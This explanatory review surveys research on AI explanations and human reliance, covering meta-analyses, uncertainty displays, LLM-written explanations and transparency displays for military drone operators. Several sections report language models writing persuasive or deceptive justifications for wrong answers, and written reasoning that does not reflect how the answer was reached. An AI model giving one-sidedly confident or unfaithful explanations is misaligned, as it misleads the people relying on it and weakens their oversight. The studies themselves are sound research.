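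For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same pattern occurs when explanations simply make people rely on the AI more, and it leaves overall accuracy unchanged. But for the book reviews, explaining the answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to see, so people learned to rely on it less.

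The confidence figure may have left little for explanations to add. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. A user could therefore find most of the mistakes by checking the low-confidence reviews more carefully, without reading an explanation. Every group with an AI saw the confidence figure, so the experiment shows only what explanations add to an answer shown with a confidence figure. They might add more to an answer shown without one.

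### Pooling the experiments

Schemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results across experiments and found that in many fields, explanations may not generally improve accuracy beyond what the AI's prediction achieves. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) took this as a reason to try showing people the AI's uncertainty instead.

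*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 papers dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so the analysis includes 370 effect sizes. These are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

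| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI together, against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
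| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone. Which comparison matters depends on whether the person could be left out. If law or policy requires an analyst to decide, a commander mainly wants to know whether the AI improves the analyst's decisions. If the detector could sort the vehicles by itself, the commander also needs to know whether adding the analyst improves the results.

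A study that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example shows the pattern in the last two rows. It used the same interface for every task, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People alone identified 81 per cent of birds correctly, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent. They judged only 55 per cent of hotel reviews correctly on their own, and with the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was still below the AI's 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If the aim is for the analyst to add something, that is a reason to give a fallible detector to a skilled analyst rather than an excellent detector to a weak analyst.

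Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the results. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, AI systems and participants. The effects varied greatly between experiments, and an average could hide a benefit in one kind of task and harm in another. Experiments that randomly give explanations to some people, as Alufaisan and colleagues' did, provide better evidence for the task they test.

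Vaccaro and colleagues recommend paying less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be harmful.

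### How much an explanation could be worth

These results leave open whether explanations failed because of their design or because there was little for them to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to tell, using decision theory. They treat an explanation as a signal and value it by the better decisions it makes possible:

value of a signal = average payoff of the best action chosen with the signal − average payoff of the best action chosen without it

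Suppose six in ten vehicles that the detector flags are launchers, and an analyst scores one point for each correct decision to report a vehicle or leave it out. With no other information, she should report them all, for an average of 0.60. Now suppose she gets a second photograph of each vehicle. Half of these photographs show a clear launch tube, and 90 per cent of those vehicles are launchers. Of the others, only 30 per cent are. She should report the vehicles with a clear tube and reject the rest:

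0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80

The photographs are therefore worth 0.20 points per vehicle. If they had moved the probabilities only to 65 and 55 per cent, she would have been better informed but would still have reported every vehicle. Her decisions would have been no better, so the photographs would have been worth nothing.

#### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

A program calculates a saliency map from the photograph and the detector's output. Imagine an analyst who has both and knows exactly how they relate to real vehicles. She already knows everything the map could tell her about the vehicle, so it doesn't change her estimate:

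probability of a launcher, given the photograph, the label and the map = probability of a launcher, given the photograph and the label

Because the map doesn't change the analyst's estimate, it doesn't change her best action either, so its value is zero. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation that a fixed method derives from the model's inputs and prediction. If the analyst has all the detector's inputs, even the label has no value to her.

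The result holds only if the user has the same inputs as the model. If the detector also uses a radar reading that the analyst cannot see, an explanation that includes the reading gives her new information. If she has all the same inputs, an explanation can help only because real people do not reason perfectly.

Explanations can improve decisions in several ways. An analyst searching a photograph for launchers may overlook a tube in shadow, and a saliency map can direct her to it with less effort than a full search. Another analyst sees all the evidence but has too little time to weigh it. An explanation can help her judge whether the detector is right, for example by showing whether it relied on features she would use herself. But someone who knows nothing about launchers or the detector's record can't interpret a highlighted tube. She needs information that bears directly on the answer,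 such as the probability that the detector is right.

#### Checking for potential before an experiment

Guo and colleagues turn this theory into three measurements. They first calculate how much a perfect reasoner could gain from the information in each case. They then collect people's decisions without explanations and calculate how much useful information those decisions leave unused. Finally, they measure experimentally how much the explanation changes people's results. No explanation can help much if the possible gain is small or people already achieve most of it.

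Guo and colleagues applied their method to the data from Bansal and colleagues' reviews. The explanations contained little useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, but they applied it after the results were known, so it still needs to be tested on a new experiment.

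Their other test case was an experiment by Lai and Tan on deceptive hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words that influenced the AI | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Words highlighted at random | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The AI was far more accurate than the people using it, so they had a lot to gain, and all three explanations helped. But randomly highlighted words, which give no information about whether a review is deceptive, helped almost as much as the real explanation. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making people more willing to follow the AI. Including a random explanation in a study is an easy way to check for this.

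The calculation is difficult for photographs because each one is unique. A program could memorise the right answer to every photograph, and the calculation would then imply that a perfect reasoner never makes a mistake. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data the program has not used, but the estimate then depends on how the cases are grouped. An army would also need to decide how much worse it is to miss a launcher than to report a tanker as one. If it can't agree on a figure, it can repeat the calculation for a range of figures.

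### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer matters much less for a single decision.

They sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the answer.

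| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Number of tasks | Did people and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were reported. The five successes also involved unusual tasks, including mazes and questions that a passage of text could answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues provide better evidence. In their maze experiments, they varied how easily people could check the same kind of answer and found less overreliance when checking was easier.

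#### What a perfect check would achieve

If an explanation let people recognise every correct answer and every mistake, they could accept the AI's correct answers and solve the other cases themselves. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person solves a share *h* of the remaining cases, then:

accuracy together = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time would still raise one person's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent and another's from 50 to 55 per cent. A detector that was right 90 per cent of the time would raise the first person's accuracy from 80 to 98 per cent. These figures assume that people are as accurate on the AI's mistakes as on other cases. If the vehicles that fool the detector also fool the analyst, she will gain less.

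Imperfect checking can still help. In a maze, highlighting 90 per cent of the path would probably save enough work to be useful. But the explanation has to fit the question. If someone asks which of three exits is nearest, showing the path to only one doesn't let them compare it with the others. Fok and Weld expect that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each. Likewise, an operator who sees a drone's route on a map of air defences would need to see alternative routes to judge whether it is the safest.

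#### Answers that an explanation cannot settle

Highlighting part of a text can let a user check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, she can confirm the answer at once. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, she still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

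Highlighted features fail as a check in two ways. The AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, as when the detector labels a tanker as a launcher and highlights a pipe that looks like a launch tube. It can also label a real launcher correctly but give a bad reason, such as the trees beside it. The analyst may then reject the correct label. Even if she doesn't, she has to identify the vehicle herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

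Users can't check some answers before they have to decide. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, so an explanation based on those records cannot show which one will reoffend. Similarly, an analyst given a forecast that a convoy will move tomorrow can check that the vehicles have refuelled, but not that their commander won't change his mind.

The usual ratios for measuring appropriate reliance are based on the outcome of each decision, so a person who follows a 99.999 per cent accurate AI has relied on it inappropriately if it happens to be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person could expect the AI to do better than she would. By that standard, an analyst can make a sensible decision that turns out badly. Applying the standard requires good estimates of both the analyst's accuracy and the AI's in similar cases.

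#### Two standards of success

Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people even if it doesn't let them verify the answer. For example, a note that the detector is unreliable in snow doesn't show whether any particular label is correct, but it can change how an analyst uses information she already has, by prompting her to rely on her own knowledge when a photograph shows snow.

Part of the disagreement comes from different standards. Fok and Weld count an explanation as successful if it helps people and AI do better together than either would alone. Guo and colleagues measure how much an explanation improves on what people would do without it. In the task of detecting deceptive hotel reviews, explanations failed Fok and Weld's stricter standard because people with the AI did worse than the AI alone, but the explanations still made people more accurate. That smaller gain is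 worth having if policy requires a person to make the decision.

The snow example also seems to go beyond the evidence. Guo and colleagues show that such a warning could help in principle, but their experimental data don't include a test of one. EQUAS's written rules, which were similar, helped people predict the AI only slightly. Checkable answers have done better in experiments so far, although in a narrower range of tasks.

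### Showing uncertainty instead

When people can't check an answer, an interface can still show how likely it is to be right. Marusich and colleagues, including four of the five researchers from the anchor experiment, compared people who worked alone, people who saw an AI's prediction, and people who also saw the prediction's uncertainty. The 445 participants each made 40 judgements about either people's income, people's credit risk or whether students would pass.

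To measure the uncertainty, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and ran the model on all of them. In this experiment, some participants saw the result as a single probability. They were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, though the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and was much smaller than the benefit of the prediction itself. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, and they took no longer to answer.

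A second experiment, with 600 people, tested whether the display mattered. Some people saw a single probability and others saw a range or distribution, drawn either as a needle on a scale or as a set of dots. The researchers expected the more detailed displays to work better but found no significant difference, so a designer can probably choose the simplest display.

These experiments had no group that received explanations, so they don't directly show that displaying uncertainty is more useful than explanations. Across many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. Marusich and colleagues think earlier results conflicted partly because researchers did not check whether the confidence figures were reliable.

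The researchers' own check does not show that the AI's probabilities were calibrated. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the detector gives a vehicle an 82 per cent chance of being a launcher, the score is about 0.03 if it is one and 0.67 if it isn't. The researchers found that scores above roughly 0.25 identified the AI's mistakes very accurately. But with two possible answers, this is true almost by definition, because an AI that gives the true answer a probability below one half will choose the wrong answer and score above 0.25.

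The researchers also used the known answers to choose their method of measuring uncertainty, and warn that choosing one without them would be "reckless and naive". A military unit wouldn't know the answers for new photographs, so it would have to check the detector's figures on older ones.

Even with the uncertainty display, few people beat the AI. In the first experiment, seven of 148 did, compared with two of 150 who saw only the prediction. In the second, 34 of 600 did. Marusich and colleagues attribute this partly to people and the AI having the same information. An analyst who knows from a separate report that a tanker unit moved into the wood yesterday has information the detector lacks, and she can tell from a low confidence figure when to use it.

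## Written explanations from language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a prediction in ordinary prose. An analyst who has never seen a saliency map needs no training to understand "the long tube on the vehicle's back suggests a launcher." The same model can rewrite the explanation for a commander or an engineer in seconds, which the drone interfaces that fill in templates can't do.

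The tone of a written explanation also need not match the chance that the answer is right. The analyst can see from the launcher detector's score of 0.82 that there is some doubt. A language model asked to justify the label "launcher" can leave that doubt out, and it can write an equally confident paragraph about a vehicle that scored 0.51.

Researchers call this kind of text a narrative explanation, and designers can produce one in two ways. They can calculate feature contributions with a method such as SHAP and have a language model put the numbers into words. Or they can have a language model make the prediction and then explain it. In the second case, no separate calculation links the reasons to the prediction.

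*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues that took the first approach. General users found the narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93 per cent of cases. They also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but agreed with its decisions no more or less than before. The study did not show whether narratives make people's decisions more accurate.

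### Neutral and persuasive prose in an Army experiment

Three of the four researchers, including Marusich of the Army Research Laboratory, had also worked on the earlier experiment with anchors. The new experiment used the second approach. The team recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year, and half judged whether a secondary school student would pass a course. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, made the predictions in March 2025. It was correct about 72 to 76 per cent of the time on income and 67 to 69 per cent on students.

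For each task, 40 people saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in one of three styles. One case was a 28-year-old executive who worked only 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted a high income for her and treated her short hours differently in each style of explanation.

| Style | Instruction to GPT-4o | How the text explained the short hours |
|---|---|---|
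| Neutral | Give an explanation | Bonuses and stock options can make up for them |
| Mildly persuasive | Use a persuasive style | They could imply a high hourly wage |
| Extremely persuasive | Use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" | They are "a strategic choice" that maximises her productivity |

Short hours are a reason to doubt that someone earns a lot, but all three texts reinterpreted them to fit the prediction, so even the neutral instruction produced an argument for it. A display of feature contributions could have shown the short hours as a negative number, like the rounded end of the launcher.

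Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right. The explanations appeared word by word, and participants could answer only when the text was complete.

| | Prediction alone | Neutral | Mildly persuasive | Extremely persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Baseline | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
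| Reliance | Baseline | Higher | Higher, but short of significance | No significant rise |
| People who beat the AI | 24 of 80 (30.0%) | 25 of 80 (31.2%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44) and accounted for only about 1 per cent of its variation, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. It also did not affect how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral text. The researchers suggest that it tapered off with the propaganda because people did not find that text convincing.

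Following an AI that is right about 70 per cent of the time should usually help, so the researchers looked into why it hadn't. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, this difference shrank because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Gains and losses could then cancel out, as in the example of the analysts and the 100 disputed vehicles. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers report no statistical test of it. Fewer people beat the AI after reading persuasive text, but this could also be due to chance.

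People took much longer to answer after extremely persuasive explanations, and their times varied widely. Timing started only when the whole text was on the screen, so it excluded the time participants spent reading as the words appeared. All three styles therefore took longer than recorded, which would matter to an analyst with hundreds of flagged vehicles to review.

GPT-4o was no longer a leading model when the researchers published, so they also gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used software to score the new texts for sentiment and persuasiveness, and the pattern across the three styles was broadly similar. They therefore expect people to respond similarly to the newer models' texts, but no participants read them.

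### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with university students in which written explanations added nothing on one task but helped a great deal on another. The first task used puzzles that show a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and students had to work out the pattern and choose the missing panel.

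Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) or a heat map from a network trained on such puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the students saw the AI's answer and was almost the same after the explanation (48.8 per cent). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

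A second experiment compared the forms of support among 100 students in five groups. Students working alone were right 24.6 per cent of the time. The four groups that saw an AI's answer, with or without additional support, scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent and did not differ significantly. Students who read Claude's explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of its errors, while those who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5 per cent, but the differences among the groups in correcting errors fell just short of significance.

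The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test that Bansal and colleagues had also drawn on. ChatGPT-5 (August 2025) supplied the answers, and the researchers selected ten questions, six of which it had answered correctly. Eighty students took part, 20 in each group.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
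|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and only they beat the AI's 60 per cent. The gain over the answer alone was 24 percentage points, which the last two columns divide into two parts:

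gain = 0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5) + 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5) = 16 + 8

Two-thirds of the improvement came from accepting right answers that the other students had rejected, and one-third from correcting errors. This is a better result than the Army experiment's because the students relied on the AI more when it was right and also corrected more of its mistakes, though they still left more than half uncorrected.

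The task probably explains much of the difference. An LSAT passage contains everything a student needs to answer the question, so if an explanation claims that an option assumes something the passage never says, the student can check. With a visual puzzle, the student has to turn a sentence about shapes back into a picture before checking it. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the numbers. In the Army experiment, rereading could not show whether a student had really passed. The results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer.

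The explanations also differed in content. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain only the best choice. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options. Students who doubted the AI's answer to a logic question could therefore read about the alternatives, which may have helped them as much as the task being verbal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause, because the tasks differed in model, explanation and subject.

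The LSAT result also rests on little data. The correction rate of 47.5 per cent represents 38 out of 80 decisions, made by 20 students about the same four wrong answers. Other mistakes might have been much harder to spot. The researchers required participants to know English well enough but did not test them, so the explanations may also have helped some students understand the questions. An intelligence analyst could benefit in a similar way from an AI that draws a conclusion from written reports and points to the relevant sentences. The experiment gives less reason to expect a benefit when the AI describes a photograph in words.

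### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Readers are poor at judging from an explanation whether a language model is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5 (2022), PaLM 2 (2023) or GPT-4o mini (2024). Participants read each explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct, without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it.

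The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' outputs therefore contained useful information about their likely errors, but readers mostly did not get it from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

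Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, raised people's confidence more than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which in turn raised it more than a single sentence stating how sure the model was. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54, compared with 0.57 for the single sentence). Designers who add detail to be thorough may therefore only make the AI's mistakes more believable.

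Steyvers and colleagues proposed beginning each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on which of three ranges the model's probability fell into. They simulated this by keeping only the responses to explanations whose wording happened to match the probability. In the simulation, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations.

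This remedy depends on the model's confidence being lower when its answer is wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the remedy would have begun those wrong explanations with "I am sure". ChatGPT-5 generated these probabilities as text when prompted for its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues calculated theirs from the models' internal scores, which the chat interface for ChatGPT-5 did not show. A designer who buys access to a chatbot may therefore be unable to use the better measure.

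### Explanations of false claims

A language model can also write reasons for an answer known to be wrong. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, a model first released in 2020, explain why false news headlines were true and true ones were false, by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because…". They kept the most coherent explanations, then asked 589 people to rate headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing the AI's verdict. About half the participants saw only a label, and the others also saw an explanation.

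| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong label | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong label thus did more than 40 per cent more damage with an explanation than without one. People who were good at resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better protected. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suspect overconfidence, but they did not objectively test what people knew.

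Participants found deceptive explanations of false headlines less convincing when the stated reasons, even if true, would not have supported the conclusion. Readers can find this kind of flaw in reasoning from the text alone, much as the LSAT students could, but they need another source to check an invented fact.

GPT-3 produced deceptive explanations in this experiment because the researchers told it what to argue for. A system built in good faith can produce the same kind of text. If it labels a tanker as a launcher and the interface then prompts it for reasons, it will probably generate reasons that support "launcher".

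### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

Designers can change how they present a language model's advice to encourage people to check it more carefully. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of doing this with 400 online participants and advice from GPT-4o. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question first without the advice, then again after seeing it. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong half the time.

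The control group saw GPT-4o's answer and explanation. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group saw an argument that implied GPT-4o's answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves.

| LSAT questions | Switched when the advice was better | Switched when the advice was no better | Ratio |
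|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. Highlighting and implied answers made people significantly less likely to follow bad advice, but also seemed to make them less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer, the simplest and cheapest of the three designs, improved the ratio significantly. None of the designs did so for the jars. On that task, relative to the time spent on their first answer, people given implied answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did. Final accuracy did not differ significantly on either task.

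Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer. Each participant in their study saw it four times, but an analyst would see it thousands of times. The LSAT result comes from only two questions, so it is weak support for relying on a disclaimer. A greater worry for military users is that participants' confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they rightly did so.

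*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. However, all three designs reduced overreliance in at least some of the tests, but they mostly failed to help people choose which advice to follow. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen better with GPT-4o's answer alone.

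### Whether written reasoning describes the computation

Whether a written explanation can describe what caused a language model's answer depends partly on when the model wrote it, though readers may naturally assume that it describes the cause. A language model generates text one piece at a time, each depending on the text before it. In the Army experiment, GPT-4o had to answer "pass" or "fail" before giving its reasons, so those reasons could not have led to the answer. They might still mention the features that mattered, but the procedure did nothing to ensure this. The three prompt styles produced quite different arguments, yet the prediction was the same in 56 of the 58 income cases and 55 of the 58 student cases.

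Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the written steps can affect the result. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test of whether they do in 16 models. The researchers removed one step at a time to see whether the answer changed, and also showed the model a single step to see whether that was enough to recover the answer. If a model really works through a chain of steps, removing one should usually change the answer, and one step alone should rarely be enough.

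Most general-purpose models failed this test, and the researchers called their reasoning "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, did much better. Removing a step changed its answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent of the time on medical questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 reasoning model, the figure was 54 per cent on mathematics. When Grok-4, also from 2025, judged the sentiment of a text, its written steps affected its answers less in reasoning mode than in ordinary mode. Users therefore can't assume that a model's written steps affect its answers just because its developer calls it a reasoning model.

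If removing a step leaves the answer unchanged, the step may still have mattered, since the model could have worked it out again or found the same information elsewhere in the text. If the answer changes, the step mattered, but the text may still leave out other influences, such as the trees beside a vehicle.

An analyst can still use such an explanation as an argument for the label. If the text mentions a launch tube, she can look for one in the photograph, and finding it is evidence for the label even if the model didn't use the tube to choose it. But she can't conclude that the model would have answered differently without the tube, or that it will work as well in open desert. To find out, someone has to remove the tube or the trees from the photograph and run the model again, as researchers do when they test a saliency map for faithfulness.

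## Displays for operators supervising autonomous vehicles

An operator supervising several autonomous vehicles often can't take as long as she needs to decide, unlike an analyst checking the launcher label on a photograph. Suppose an operator supervises four drones, and one of them proposes a new route to a bridge it has to photograph. She has 40 seconds to accept or change the plan before the drone reaches the turning point, and she isn't watching the other three while she reads about this one.

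An operator supervising autonomous vehicles has to do more than judge whether one proposal is sound. She also has to notice what is happening around her vehicles, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next, which researchers call situation awareness. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, therefore ask how much of its plans, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty an autonomous system should display. They call this agent transparency.

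### The Army's three levels

In 2014, Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). It has three levels, which *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) sets out. The drone's proposal might look like this at each of them:

| Level | What the display covers | What the operator reads |
|---|---|---|
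| 1 | The agent's state, goal and intended action | Drone 3 will fly to the bridge by the northern route. Battery 64 per cent. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it considered | The valley route is four minutes shorter but passes within range of the radar on the hill. Both routes avoid the hospital. |
| 3 | The expected outcome, the chance of failure and the uncertainty | Arrival at 14:20 with 30 per cent battery. 85 per cent chance of avoiding detection. The wind forecast is two hours old, so arrival could be six minutes late. |

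The operator can tell from the plan alone that the drone is heading for the wrong bridge. If she knows that an air strike destroyed the radar this morning, she can tell from the reasoning that the detour is pointless. The prediction matters if a convoy is due to cross at 14:23, because a late drone would miss it.

The Army's model lists kinds of information but leaves designers to decide how to show them, and researchers have disagreed about which information belongs at each level. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the model. All 17 compared displays that showed less information with displays that showed more. If people do best with all three levels on the screen, the predictions alone may have helped them, or they may have needed the combination.

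### Choosing between two plans

In six of the 17 experiments, people had to respond to the system's proposals. In two of these six, software proposed plans for defending a base with land, air and sea vehicles, and participants had to pick the best one by considering the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. In one of the two, people accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones when the display showed more information. In the other, people also gave more correct responses. However, one study with several unmanned vehicles found that people responded more slowly to proposals when they saw more information, and another found little effect on speed.

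*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment at the University of Western Australia. The researchers first consulted Australian Defence about the display. The participants, 193 students and local people, each completed 120 missions. In each mission, they chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily an enemy could discover them. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change a vehicle's figures. A program called the Recommender recommended one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B.

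All participants saw the Recommender's final score for each vehicle on each factor. Half also saw which hazards it had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a drone's journey but the Recommender adds only 10. A participant who sees these adjustments can find the mistake by comparing the 10 beside the bar with the 14 on the map, while one who sees only the final score has to recalculate it.

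| | Final scores only | Scores and working |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 88% | 94% |
| Correct rejections, with a 90 per cent reliable Recommender | 67% | 65% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

Showing the working made people faster and reduced their workload, even though it put more on the screen. It also prevented a form of under-reliance. Correct acceptances fell among people who saw only the scores if the Recommender was 65 per cent reliable instead of 90 per cent, but the Recommender's reliability made no significant difference among those who saw the working.

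Seeing the Recommender's working did not make people better at rejecting its bad plans. They accepted about a third of the more reliable Recommender's bad plans whichever display they had. People who saw the working rejected 76 per cent of bad plans from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked less when the advice was usually good, as the cost-benefit account of overreliance predicts. However, the more reliable Recommender used faulty information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and in some of those its plan was still right, so each person's rejection rate is based on very few decisions.

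The measure of correct acceptances was unusually strict because participants had to choose Plan A when it was right and also say correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. The rise from 88 to 94 per cent could therefore mean that people accepted more good plans, or that they became better at judging the information. Trust ratings did not differ between the two displays.

Participants had 60 seconds for each mission, but correct decisions took less than 20 seconds on average, so most people were probably under little time pressure. The researchers did not vary the time limit. They also gave participants one mission at a time, so nobody had to neglect another vehicle to read the display.

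Later studies with similar tasks help identify which information matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one. About half also saw how confident the automation was. Transparency made people more accurate, but the confidence information did not. The second result raises doubts about the Army's model, which includes uncertainty among the things an operator needs to see.

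In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the recommendation from the information that accompanied it. The extra information improved decisions only when people also had a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. Perhaps people used the information mainly to check a recommended answer.

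These gains are modest. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a study of letting operators choose what they see, uses an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, between small and medium, from the same researchers' earlier work to plan its first experiment.

### Watching a vehicle that needs no decision

In another six experiments in the review, participants only monitored an autonomous system. In some of these, they watched video of a simulated robot accompanying a squad of soldiers and also looked out for threats. In one version, the display showed the robot's remaining resources, its priorities as it followed the squad, the expected effect on its resources and how uncertain these predictions were.

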